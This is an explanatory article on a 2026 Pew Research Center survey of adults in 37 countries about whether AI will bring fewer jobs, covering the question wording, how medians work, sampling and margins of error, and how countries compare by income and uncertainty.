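# The 2026 Pew survey of 37 countries on AI and jobs

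## What Pew asked and what people answered

In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 37 countries how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. The technology news site TechSpot, in *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), reported the median, or middle value, of the 37 national percentages for each answer: 46% said fewer jobs, 9% said more jobs, 13% said AI would not make much difference and 25% were not sure.

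Pew published the findings on 17 September 2026 in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, a report by Laura Silver, Richard Wike, Moira Fagan and Jordan Lippert. The title compares only two of the four answers, and the gap between those two is wide. But the median share of adults expecting job losses was 46%, so fewer than half gave that answer in at least 19 of the 37 countries.

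Pew calls itself a nonpartisan "fact tank" and takes no policy positions. It runs opinion polls and does demographic and other data-driven research on subjects including religion, migration and the news media. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American charity and its primary funder, according to another recent Pew report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026).

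The jobs question is one part of the September report. Other chapters cover how much people have heard about AI, what young people think of it, why concern is higher in rich countries, and whether people trust China, the United States or the European Union to regulate it. Pew also asked whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, and whether its growing use in daily life made people feel more excited or more concerned.

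### The question

Pew put the jobs question to Americans in June 2026, and the questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) has the exact wording. It opens with "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years" and continues "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to". The respondent then picks one of four endings:

- More jobs
- Fewer jobs
- Will not make much difference
- Not sure

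People in the other 36 countries answered about their own country.

In the American survey, Pew varied the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" between respondents so that neither benefited from always being listed first. The other two options, one of which was "not sure", always came last. Pew counted "not sure" separately from "no answer", which covered people who skipped the question online or refused to answer it by telephone. Only 1% of Americans were in this "no answer" group.

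When a poll openly offers "not sure" as an answer, some people who lean one way will choose it. But a poll without that option pushes people with no view to guess, and their guesses then look like opinions. A median of a quarter chose "not sure" in this survey, so the option has a large effect on the other figures. A poll that left it out would probably get different numbers, even from the same public.

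The *fewer-jobs share* is the percentage of all adults in a country who say AI will lead to fewer jobs there over the next 20 years. The *not-sure share* is the percentage who answer that they are not sure how AI will affect jobs. Horváth (2026), in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444, reported that 50% of Hungarians expected fewer jobs, 17% expected no great change and 6% expected more, while over a quarter were unsure. Excluding people who were unsure raises the percentage expecting fewer jobs to 68% (50 out of 73). Both figures are correct, but the usual one is the 50%, which counts all adults.

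### What the wording leaves open

The question concerns the whole country, so people's answers may differ from what they expect for themselves. A plumber who feels safe, for example, can answer "fewer jobs" because of what might happen to office workers. *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), also from Pew, covers personal prospects. It reported that lower- and middle-income workers were more likely than others to say AI would lead to fewer job opportunities for them. Those results and the 37-country figures cannot substitute for each other, because the 2025 question was different and was put only to workers in one country.

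The answers also don't show how many jobs people expect AI to eliminate. Someone who thinks AI will remove one job in a hundred and someone who thinks it will remove half of them both choose "fewer jobs". Pew did not ask which occupations would shrink, how likely respondents thought the loss was, or how bad it would be. Someone could expect fewer jobs and not mind much, for instance if they also expect shorter working lives or a shortage of workers as the population ages. Most people who expect fewer jobs probably do see that as bad news, but the question measures only what they expect.

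The question covers the next 20 years, to about 2046. An economy could lose many jobs in that time and then create others. Someone who expects heavy losses by 2030 and a recovery by 2040 has no obvious answer to give, and two people who both expect this could reasonably choose differently. Because the question is about the long term, a high share of people expecting fewer jobs does not conflict with low unemployment today.

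The word "fewer" is also somewhat ambiguous. Read strictly, "lead to fewer jobs" means fewer than there would be without AI, counting both the jobs AI removes and the jobs it creates. Probably not many people work this through in the few seconds they spend on a survey question. Some will count lay-offs but not new occupations. Others will compare 2046 with today, and that comparison depends on much besides AI. Nigeria's working-age population is growing fast, so the country may well have more jobs in 20 years whatever happens to the technology, while Hungary's population is shrinking. It is hard to judge how much this affects the results, but it could make answers differ between countries even where people hold the same view of AI.

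The 2026 jobs question also does not define AI, so one respondent may have a chatbot in mind and another a factory robot or a machine that does not yet exist. Pew has sometimes defined the term. In 2021, before asking Americans whether AI made them excited or concerned, it explained that AI programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples.

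A short question has these drawbacks, but it is easier to translate than a long one and suggests few ideas to respondents. Pew can also repeat it word for word, as it did in the United States, the only country where it had asked the question before. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. That is an increase of 7 *percentage points* (the difference between the two percentages), or about 11%. The vagueness of "fewer jobs" cannot easily explain the increase, because the wording stayed the same.

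### How to read the medians

Pew used medians in its previous international report on the subject, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), by Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, which covered 25 countries. In a note to readers of that report, Pew describes the median percentage as the middle number in a sorted list of all the percentages. For the jobs question, the median for the fewer-jobs answer is the 19th of the 37 countries' sorted percentages, with 18 on either side. The median for each of the other three answers is found the same way, from its own sorted list.

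A smaller example makes the consequences easier to see. The five countries below are invented.

| Country | Fewer jobs | Not much difference | More jobs | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| D | 60% | 12% | 8% | 20% | 100% |
| E | 75% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **12%** | **8%** | **25%** | **95%** |

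The fewer-jobs shares in order are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75%, so the median is 50%, the figure for Country C. If Country E's share rose from 75% to 95%, the median would still be 50%. The main advantage of using the median is that one or two countries with extreme results can't shift it towards them as they would an average.

The median does not account for population. Suppose Country A has 900 million adults and the other four have 25 million each. Of the billion adults in the five countries, about 326 million, or 33%, expect fewer jobs, but the median is still 50%. In the actual survey, India, with around a billion adults, counts exactly as much as Hungary, with about eight million. The 46% therefore describes the country in the middle of the list. It is not the share of people in the 37 countries, or in the world, who expect fewer jobs, and most of the world's countries were not surveyed.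 A figure weighted by population could be higher or lower, depending mainly on the answers in the few largest countries.

The four published medians add up to 93%, but no answers are missing. Medians for different answers can come from different countries, so they need not add up to 100%. In the table, every row adds up to 100, but the medians add up to 95. The medians for "fewer jobs" and "not sure" come from Country C, and those for the other two answers come from Country D, so no single public gave that set of answers. With other figures, the total could exceed 100.

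Rounding and people who gave no answer can also shift a total, though usually by much less. In the 2026 results for the United States, which involve no medians because they cover a single country, 71% answered fewer jobs, 5% more jobs, 10% not much difference and 14% not sure, while 1% gave no answer. These figures add up to 101% because Pew rounds each one to a whole number.

For the same reason, subtracting one median from another is risky. In the table, the median for "fewer jobs" is 42 points above the median for "more jobs", but the gaps in the five individual countries are 5, 30, 45, 52 and 70 points, with a median of 45. The 37-point difference between Pew's medians of 46% and 9% is likewise only a rough guide to the gap in a typical country. It is large enough that the general conclusion hardly depends on whether the typical gap is somewhat larger or smaller.

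### High-income and middle-income countries

Much of the report compares high-income countries with middle-income countries. Pew bases these groups on the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies by national income per person into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income. Pew's middle-income group combines the lower-middle and upper-middle classes.

The middle-income group is therefore very mixed. It includes both India and Malaysia, although income per person is several times higher in Malaysia. The label also describes the country, not the respondent. A wealthy lawyer in Lagos counts towards the middle-income results and a poor pensioner in Sydney towards the high-income ones, so a difference between the two groups does not by itself show that richer people are more pessimistic about jobs.

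Pew calculates the median for one group of countries in the same way, using a shorter list. For example, The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) cites a median of 43% who trust China to regulate AI. That is the middle value from seven middle-income countries, and with so few, adding or removing one could change it noticeably.

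## How the answers were collected and how precise they are

Pew surveyed 36 of the 37 countries through its Global Attitudes Survey, a set of national surveys that polling firms carry out for it every year. In the United States, it used the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited adults who answer Pew's questions several times a year.

The News International reported that the survey reached more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026. Most of the fieldwork took place in the spring round of the Global Attitudes Survey, which ran from 8 February to 13 May, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026). The Wire's *The World Has Lost Faith in Trump*, which covers another report from that round, gives the same dates and a total of 36 countries. Ground News' *Trump, US receive overwhelmingly negative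 reviews in new Pew global survey* gives the number of respondents as 42,151, an average of about 1,170 per country. A typical national sample was probably nearer 1,000 or 1,100, because in past years Pew has interviewed far more people in India than elsewhere, which raises the average.

Another published total fits this estimate. Baptist News Global's *Worldwide, both Israel and Netanyahu are not liked* reported 44,657 respondents for a Pew study of attitudes to Israel, also from the spring survey. Adding the 3,507 Americans whom Pew surveyed in March to 42,151 and leaving out Israel gives the same total if the Israeli sample was 1,001 people.

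### Which American survey supplied the 71%

Pew first published the American figure, 71% for "fewer jobs", in *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a month before the international report. The figure comes from the panel's 195th wave, which surveyed 3,488 people from 22 to 28 June. TechSpot reported the same 71% from the September report.

Pew ran at least two other panel surveys in the same months, but neither is likely to be the source of the 71%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) used a wave of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, and Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* used the March wave. The June results sheet (Pew Research Center, 2026) lists earlier results for each repeated question, and the only one for the jobs question is from August 2024, so Pew probably did not ask it in February or March. Interviewing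 in the other 36 countries stopped on 13 May, so the "June" in "February to June" must also refer to an American wave.

The total of more than 50,000 probably includes a second American wave. The American sample from June and the 42,151 people surveyed abroad add up to only 45,639. Adding the February wave, which was also about AI, brings the total to 50,758. Pew's international AI report the year before also drew on two American waves, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025). If the total does include both waves, about 45,600 people were in the samples for the jobs question.

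Americans therefore answered at least 40 days after the last respondent abroad, and more than four months after the first. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month since 2024. At that pace, the delay might have raised the American figure by about one point relative to the others. That is a small effect, but some of the gaps between countries are also small.

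### Finding the respondents

To recruit its American panel, Pew posts a letter and a small payment to a random sample of households from the Postal Service's address list. The list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). In each household, Pew invites the adult with the next birthday, so that the panel isn't made up of whoever is keenest to join. Pew has recruited by post since 2018. Before that, it dialled random telephone numbers, and some members recruited that way may still be on the panel.

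For the June wave, Pew selected 4,069 panel members and 3,488 answered, a response rate of 86%. It selected every non-Hispanic Asian member, to have enough of them to analyse separately, and sampled everyone else at rates meant to match the population. Pew paid respondents $5 to $20, paying more to people from groups that seldom answer surveys.

Pew has no panel of its own in most other countries, so the polling firms have to find new people each year. They usually dial randomly generated numbers for telephone surveys. For face-to-face surveys, they usually pick districts at random, then households within each district, then one adult in each household. Interviewing several people in the same district saves much travel, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten scattered across the country.

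### Translation and interviewing

The American survey was available in English and Spanish. The other 36 needed many more languages, and a national sample in a country such as India or Nigeria needs several. A translator's small choices can affect the answers. "Not sure" could be translated as "I don't know", which suits people with no opinion, or as "I'm not certain", which also suits people who lean one way but have doubts. The second version would probably attract more people, including some who would otherwise have said "fewer jobs".

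The 2026 Global Attitudes Survey used three interview modes (face to face, telephone and online). The polling firms Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre directed the work. Interviewers in India and Pakistan worked face to face, according to Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026). Pew's *Methodology* also specifies face-to-face interviews for Israel, the West Bank and East Jerusalem, the last two of which Pew surveys as one territory.

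For the other countries, Pew's past practice is a fair guide to how it collected the answers, though it sometimes changes the method it uses in a country. In recent years it has mostly interviewed people by phone in western Europe, Greece, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and in their homes in Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia. In Australia it has used an online panel.

Of the 3,488 Americans who responded in June, 3,362 (96%) took the survey online and 126 spoke to an interviewer by telephone. SSRS, the firm that ran the survey, sent the online group up to two email reminders and called the telephone group up to six times. Pew then checked for people who had skipped many questions or always picked the first or last answer, and it removed two respondents. Checking for people who always picked the last answer matters for the jobs question because "not sure" came last, so they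 would count as unsure about AI.

### Weighting and combining

A sample never matches the population exactly, so pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of a sample, each young man's answers count twice.

Pew weights its American panel in stages. Each member's starting weight reflects how likely Pew was to recruit that person. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel matches the population on age, sex, education, race, region and several less common measures, including volunteering, frequency of internet use, religion, party and voting in the 2024 presidential election. It makes the same adjustment again for the people who completed the survey. Finally, it trims the largest and smallest 1% of weights so that no single respondent has too much influence on the results.

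Weighting on internet use makes sense for a survey about AI that most people take online, but it may not fully correct the sample. Of the June respondents, 1,919 used AI chatbots and 1,568 did not, and Pew does not weight on chatbot use. If the panel has too many chatbot users for reasons that general internet use doesn't capture, and if they see the future of jobs differently, the 71% will still reflect some of that imbalance.

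After weighting, Pew takes the median of the 37 national percentages. That median, 46%, depends mainly on the few countries near the middle of the list, each of which has a margin of error of three or four points. The total sample size is therefore a poor guide to the median's precision, even though a simple random sample of 50,000 people from a single population would have a margin of about 0.4 points.

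### The margin of error

The *margin of error* is the range around a survey percentage within which the true figure would fall in 95 of 100 such samples, counting only the error that comes from questioning a sample and not everybody. The formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( deff × p × (1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the percentage written as a decimal, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The *design effect*, or deff, is how many times larger weighting and clustered sampling make an estimate's variance than it would be with a simple random sample. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a design effect of 2 makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

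Weighting contributes to the design effect because unequal weights make estimates less precise. Suppose 500 people have a weight of 1.5 and another 500 have a weight of 0.5. The usual approximation multiplies the number of respondents by the sum of the squared weights and divides by the square of the summed weights. That gives 1,000 × 1,250 / 1,000², or 1.25. The 1,000 interviews are then as informative as 800 from a simple random sample.

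Clustering also multiplies the design effect by roughly 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of interviews in each district and ρ measures how alike neighbours' answers are. With ten interviews per district and a ρ of 0.05, that factor is 1.45. A survey with both features would have a design effect of about 1.25 × 1.45, or 1.8.

For an American survey of 1,031 people in March 2025, SSRS reported a design effect of 1.54 and a margin of error of 3.8 points. The formula gives the same margin with these figures and a *p* of 0.5. Without the design effect, the margin would have been 3.1 points.

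Pew's margin of error for the June wave is 1.8 points, which implies a design effect of only about 1.2. Pollsters normally quote the margin for a result of 50%, where it is widest. For the United States result of 71%, it narrows to about 1.6 points, giving a range of roughly 69% to 73%.

### The United States against South Korea and Greece

In the September report, 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, a larger share than in the United States. Greece came fourth, with 68%. Testing whether two countries differ requires the margin of error for the gap between them, which is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

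The calculations below use the American sample size of 3,488 and its published margin of error. For South Korea and Greece, they use an assumed sample size of 1,000 each, slightly below the average for the 36 countries, and an assumed design effect of 1.5.

For South Korea, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1.5 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), or 3.2 points. Combining it with the American margin of 1.6 points gives a margin of √(3.2² + 1.6²), or about 3.6 points, for the difference between the two countries. The measured gap is 5 points, so the true difference is likely between 1.4 and 8.6 points. That range excludes zero, so South Korea's lead is statistically significant.

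For Greece, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1.5 × 0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000), or 3.5 points. The margin for the gap between Greece and the United States is 3.9 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap, so the true difference could be anywhere from a Greek lead of 0.9 points to an American lead of 6.9.

The assumed design effect could be wrong, so the table repeats both calculations with other values.

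| Design effect abroad | Margin for the gap with South Korea (gap: 5 points) | Margin for the gap with Greece (gap: 3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The gap with South Korea is larger than the margin in every row, and with 1,000 interviews the design effect would have to exceed 3 for the margin to be larger than the gap. The gap with Greece is smaller than the margin in every row, even the one that treats the Greek survey as a simple random sample. Detecting a difference between the two countries would require a Greek sample equivalent to about 1,320 simple random interviews, or nearly 2,000 actual interviews at a design effect of 1.5.

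Third place is therefore not statistically distinct from fourth. The United States is still probably more pessimistic than Greece, with a probability of about 93%, assuming no prior knowledge and counting only sampling error. But another pair of samples could easily reverse their order, so a headline that depends on the United States being third rather than fourth is not well supported.

Rounding adds a little more uncertainty. A reported gap of 3 points between whole percentages could be anything from 2 to 4 points, and a gap of 5 could be anything from 4 to 6. An unrounded gap of 4 points would be just about enough to distinguish the United States from Greece statistically, but with a design effect of 2, it would not be enough to distinguish the United States from South Korea.

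### Errors outside the margin

The formula assumes that everyone selected can be reached, agrees to take part and understands the question in the same way, which no survey achieves.

Refusal is the most visible problem. The 86% response rate for June covers only people already on the panel. Only 12% of the people who were sent a recruitment letter answered the recruitment survey, and 74% of those Pew then invited to the panel agreed to join. In June, 40% of those who had joined were still active, and 86% of the active members selected took part. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

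A low response rate biases a result only if respondents still differ from non-respondents after weighting. When 97% of the sample is missing, nearly all of that difference shows up in the result. If non-respondents were 3 points less likely to expect job losses than respondents of the same age, education, voting record and so on, the true American figure would be about 68%, level with Greece. Non-response could also have shifted Greece's figure in either direction.

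Some people have no chance of being selected. The American survey leaves out people in prisons and nursing homes, people whose address is not on the postal list, and people who speak neither English nor Spanish. Telephone surveys miss people without a telephone, and firms that interview face to face often skip remote or dangerous districts. Pew describes its samples as national "unless otherwise noted". These gaps probably change most national figures by no more than a percentage point or two, though they could matter more in countries with large inaccessible areas.

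### How interview mode affects "not sure"

People answering on a screen can see "not sure" beside the other answers and easily choose it. In an interview, someone may feel awkward about having no opinion and pick a side. But hearing the answers read aloud may also lead more people to choose "not sure", because it comes last and people tend to remember the last item in a spoken list best. The interviewer may also accept a quick "don't know" or wait for a more definite answer. It isn't clear which of these effects is strongest, and this may differ between countries.

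In June, 14% of Americans chose "not sure" on the jobs question. When Pew Research Center asked whether AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned, without offering "not sure" as an option, only 1% gave no answer. The comparison is imperfect because the second question had an easy middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. Only 126 people answered by telephone, so even a 20-point difference between telephone and online answers would have moved the unweighted American total by less than one point.

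The effect of mode could be much larger between countries, because one country's whole sample may have answered in a different mode from another's. The best way to measure the effect is to assign people to modes at random. Pew did this in 2014 with about 3,000 members of its American panel, half of whom answered 60 questions online and half by telephone. The results differed by 5.5 points on average, and by 18 points on the question with the largest gap. Chance alone would produce an average difference of one or two points between groups of that size, so the typical effect of mode was somewhat smaller than 5.5. The experiment took place only in the United States and did not include face-to-face interviews or the question about AI and jobs.

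An effect of that size would still matter here. If another survey mode had cut the American not-sure share from 14% to 9%, and the 5 points had gone to the other three answers in proportion to their size, the fewer-jobs share would have risen from 71% to about 75%, almost level with South Korea's. If Pew telephoned South Koreans again in 2026, the difference in mode could account for much of the gap between the two countries, even though that gap easily passes the statistical test.

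The comparison between rich and poor countries has the same weakness, because Pew has usually interviewed face to face in poorer countries and by telephone or online in richer ones. If people answer differently to an interviewer in their home than online, part of that difference will look like an effect of national income. A difference of around 5 points due to interview method could explain a gap of 4 or 5 points between two countries, but not one of 20 or 30.

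## How the 37 countries compare

Among the countries with published figures, South Korea and Australia are the most pessimistic, with 76% of adults in each expecting fewer jobs. Nigeria is the least pessimistic, at 26%.

The World Bank currently classes 18 of the 37 countries as high-income and 19 as middle-income, and the table below follows that division. Pew Research Center (2026) published all four American answers in its June results sheet, and Horváth (2026) reported the Hungarian ones. Most of the other fewer-jobs shares come from *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a short item by the Russian political news agency АПН. News reports also gave Japan's share as 49% and put the not-sure share above 35% in eight countries. A dash marks an answer missing from these reports.

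| Country | Fewer jobs | Not much difference | More jobs | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-income** | | | | |
| Australia | 76% | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 76% | – | – | – |
| United States | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| Greece | 68% | – | – | – |
| Britain | 61% | – | – | – |
| Canada | 61% | – | – | – |
| France | 60% | – | – | – |
| Hungary | 50% | 17% | 6% | over 25% |
| Japan | 49% | – | – | – |
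| **Middle-income** | | | | |
| Nigeria | 26% | – | 27% | – |
| Colombia | – | – | – | over 35% |
| India | – | – | – | over 35% |
| Kenya | – | – | – | over 35% |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | over 35% |
| Mexico | – | – | – | over 35% |
| Philippines | – | – | – | over 35% |
| Sri Lanka | – | – | – | over 35% |
| Thailand | – | – | – | over 35% |
| **37-country median** | **46%** | **13%** | **9%** | **25%** |

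АПН, TechSpot and Horváth all give 76% for Australia and South Korea, and their 71% for the United States matches Pew's sheet. Both АПН and TechSpot give the two Nigerian figures. Only АПН gives the shares for Greece, Britain, Canada and France, but there is no obvious reason to doubt them, since its other figures agree with those of the other sources.

The other nine high-income countries are Chile, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Singapore, Spain and Sweden. The other ten middle-income ones are Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, Ghana, Indonesia, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa, Turkey, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. France is last on АПН's list of the seven countries where people most often expect job losses, so the share of people expecting fewer jobs is presumably 60% or lower in all 19 of these.

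### Is it 34 countries or 36?

News reports differ on whether people in 34 or 36 of the 37 countries lean towards expecting job losses. Both numbers are correct, but for different questions, and the number for a third question is much lower.

| Question | Number of countries | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Do more people expect fewer jobs than expect more jobs? | 36 | Nigeria |
| Is "fewer jobs" the most common of the four answers? | 34 | Nigeria, the Philippines, Thailand |
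| Do more than half of adults expect fewer jobs? | between 7 and 16 | at least 21 countries |

According to АПН, Nigeria is the only country where people more often expect AI to create jobs than to destroy them, which leaves 36 countries where they do not. Lippert and colleagues make the same comparison in the title of the Pew report.

TechSpot says that in 34 countries, more people expect fewer jobs than expect more jobs. Its examples suggest that 34 is actually the number of countries where "fewer jobs" is the most common answer. The three exceptions it names are Nigeria, where "more jobs" is a point ahead, and Thailand and the Philippines, where more people picked "not sure" than "fewer jobs". Removing these three from the 37 leaves 34, but "fewer jobs" could still be ahead of "more jobs" in Thailand and the Philippines.

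The 34 could also come from the way pollsters often decline to call a small gap a difference. If "fewer" only narrowly led "more" in Thailand and the Philippines, Pew might have set those two aside along with Nigeria. The count from the plain percentages would still be 36, unless "fewer" and "more" were exactly tied in one of those two countries, which АПН's wording does not quite rule out.

Pessimists outnumber optimists in 36 of the 37 countries, and job loss is the leading expectation in 34.

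Nigeria is the exception by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The margin for the gap between two answers from the same sample is 1.96 × √(deff × (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, deff is the design effect and n is the number of interviews. With 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 1.5, the margin for Nigeria is about 5.5 points. Nigerians are evenly split as far as the survey can show, and another sample could easily have put pessimists ahead there, as in the other 36 countries. Optimists do not have a clear lead in any of the 37 countries.

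Between seven and 17 of the 37 countries have a majority who expect AI to cut jobs. The seven known majorities range from 76% in Australia and South Korea to 60% in France. The median is 46%, so at most 18 countries can be above it. Two of those are Hungary at 50% and Japan at 49%, which leaves at most 16 majorities, or 17 if Hungary's figure was slightly more than half before rounding. More than half of the countries surveyed therefore have no majority who expect AI to cut jobs.

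### Richer countries are more pessimistic, up to a point

*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. TechSpot describes the share who expect this as "much lower in poorer countries".

The national figures allow a rough check on this. The median across the 37 countries is 46%, so 19 of them are at or below that level. Nine of the 18 high-income countries are above it, so at least ten of those 19 must be middle-income. That is more than half of the 19 middle-income countries, so their median cannot be higher than 46%. The median for the nine high-income countries in the table is 61%. That is probably too high for the whole group, since news reports tend to quote the most extreme results, but some difference between the groups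 would very likely remain with all 18 included.

GDP per person gives a finer scale than two income classes. The next table uses approximate figures for 2024, adjusted for differences in prices and rounded to the nearest $5,000, for the ten countries with a published fewer-jobs share. The fourth column has the share that each country would have if it lay exactly on the straight line that best fits all ten:

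fewer-jobs share = 24.6 + 6.4 × (GDP per person in tens of thousands of dollars)

| Country | GDP per person | Fewer-jobs share | Share on the line | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $85,000 | 71% | 79% | −8 |
| Australia | $70,000 | 76% | 69% | +7 |
| Canada | $65,000 | 61% | 66% | −5 |
| South Korea | $60,000 | 76% | 63% | +13 |
| Britain | $60,000 | 61% | 63% | −2 |
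| France | $60,000 | 60% | 63% | −3 |
| Japan | $50,000 | 49% | 57% | −8 |
| Greece | $45,000 | 68% | 53% | +15 |
| Hungary | $45,000 | 50% | 53% | −3 |
| Nigeria | $10,000 | 26% | 31% | −5 |

On this line, an extra $10,000 of GDP per person goes with about 6 more points of pessimism. The correlation is 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Most of that correlation comes from Nigeria. Without Nigeria, the correlation among the remaining nine countries, all high-income, falls to 0.57, and the slope falls to between 4 and 5 points per $10,000. If income and pessimism were unrelated, nine countries would still show a correlation at least that strong about one time in nine.

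The missing high-income countries probably weaken the slope further. Singapore, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany all have a higher GDP per person than Britain, and none is on АПН's list of the most pessimistic countries. If their shares are 60% or lower, all four are well below the line. For Singapore, where GDP per person is around $150,000, the line gives an impossible share of about 120%, so a straight line can't describe the whole range.

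Pessimism about jobs probably rises between middle-income and high-income countries and then more or less levels off. In a rich country, the share of people who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs is more likely to be 50% or 60% than 30%, but differences in wealth among rich countries seem to predict that share much less well.

### Neighbours that differ

Income doesn't explain much of the difference between South Korea and Japan. They are neighbours with export industries, ageing populations and fairly similar incomes, yet their shares expecting fewer jobs are 27 points apart, more than half the gap between Australia and Nigeria. Japan's share is also slightly below Hungary's, although Japan's GDP per person is higher.

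Greece is the furthest from the line. It is one of the poorest high-income countries but the fourth most pessimistic of all 37. Hungary has about the same GDP per person, but its share is 18 points lower. Britain and France are considerably richer than both, and their shares fall between the two. Among these four countries, there is no sign that pessimism varies with income within Europe, though including the six other European countries Pew surveyed could reveal a different pattern.

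The four mainly English-speaking countries in the table also differ. Australia is at 76%, the United States at 71%, and Canada and Britain at 61%. The 10-point gap between the United States and Canada is perhaps surprising, since Americans and Canadians watch much of the same television and work in closely linked economies. A difference in interview mode may account for a few points of it.

Among middle-income countries, the clearest contrast is between Nigeria and Kenya, which are both lower-middle-income. In Kenya, "fewer jobs" was the most common answer even though more than 35% were not sure, so its share must be at least 36%, or 10 points above Nigeria's. Nothing suggests a single African view of AI and jobs, which would be hard to establish from the survey's four sub-Saharan countries.

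### Where people are not sure

All eight countries with a reported "not sure" share above 35% are middle-income. If the eight were drawn at random from the 37, this would happen only about once in 500 draws. The three most pessimistic countries all have "not sure" shares below the median of 25%. The share is 14% in the United States and at most about 24% in Australia and South Korea, because 76% of people there chose "fewer jobs".

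The eight countries together have about 2 billion inhabitants, most of them in India, which is 44% of the population of the 37 countries. The median of 25% gives little idea of how many people live where uncertainty is this common.

The pattern is less clear within the middle-income group. Malaysia is one of its richest members, with a GDP per person not far below Greece's after adjusting for prices, but more than 35% of Malaysians were not sure. Bangladesh, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan are all much poorer, but none is among the eight. Five of the eight are in South or South-East Asia (India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand), two are in Latin America and one is in Africa. Region may matter as much as income. Translation and interviewing could also have affected the answers.

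A large share of "not sure" answers lowers the percentage for every other answer, including "fewer jobs", so an undecided country can easily be mistaken for an optimistic one. Excluding the "not sure" answers helps to separate the two. Among the remaining respondents, 83% of Americans (71 out of 86) expect fewer jobs, compared with 68% of Hungarians.

In six of the eight uncertain countries (Colombia, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico and Sri Lanka), "fewer jobs" was the most common answer, ahead of "not sure". That sets a minimum for the share of people with a view who said "fewer jobs". If 36% of adults were not sure, then more than 36% said "fewer jobs" and at most 64% gave a definite answer, so "fewer jobs" made up over 56% of definite answers. If more than 36% were not sure, the minimum is higher, because the "fewer jobs" share must be larger and the group with a view is smaller.

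In each of these six countries, most people who have a view expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Among those people, the results are closer to Hungary's than the headline percentages are. In a hypothetical country where 40% of adults say "fewer jobs" and 36% are not sure, the "fewer jobs" share would be 31 points below that of the United States among all adults, but only about 20 points below among people with a definite answer. About a third of the gap in pessimism would therefore come from the difference in uncertainty.

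This adjustment assumes that people who were not sure can be left out, which is debatable because they might have divided differently from everyone else if Pew had pressed them for an answer. They may know less about AI, or they may have thought about it more and decided that nobody can forecast employment in 2046. The all-adults percentage is still the better headline figure, but readers comparing countries need the not-sure share next to it.

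Nigeria is not among the eight uncertain countries, so its not-sure share is presumably 35% or lower. If so, at most 40% of Nigerians with a view expect fewer jobs, and uncertainty cannot explain a figure that low. In Nigeria, 26% of people expect AI to lead to fewer jobs and 27% expect more, compared with 71% and 5% in the United States.

In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure", which doesn't show that either public is relaxed about AI and jobs. "Fewer jobs" may have been well behind or only just behind.

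### Who is missing

The 37 countries have about 4.4 billion inhabitants, a little over half of the world's population. Together with the United States, the places in Pew Research Center's spring survey include seven of the world's ten most populous countries, all but China, Russia and Ethiopia. Egypt, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Vietnam and Iran, with roughly 90 to 120 million people each, are also missing.

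The survey counts the West Bank and East Jerusalem together as one of the 37 countries and excludes Gaza. It covers no Arab state and no former Soviet republic.

The survey also includes no countries from the World Bank's low-income class, such as Uganda or Afghanistan. It therefore can't show whether people in the poorest countries are the least worried about jobs, as the trend across high-income and middle-income countries would suggest. They might well resemble the undecided publics of South-East Asia more than they resemble Nigerians.

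The survey is global in that it covers every inhabited continent, but high-income and European countries are overrepresented relative to their populations. High-income countries make up 49% of the list but have 23% of its population. Ten of the 37 countries are European and together have 9% of the population, while the four South Asian countries have 43%. Since richer countries tend to be more pessimistic, the median of 46% is probably higher than it would be with fewer rich countries on the list.

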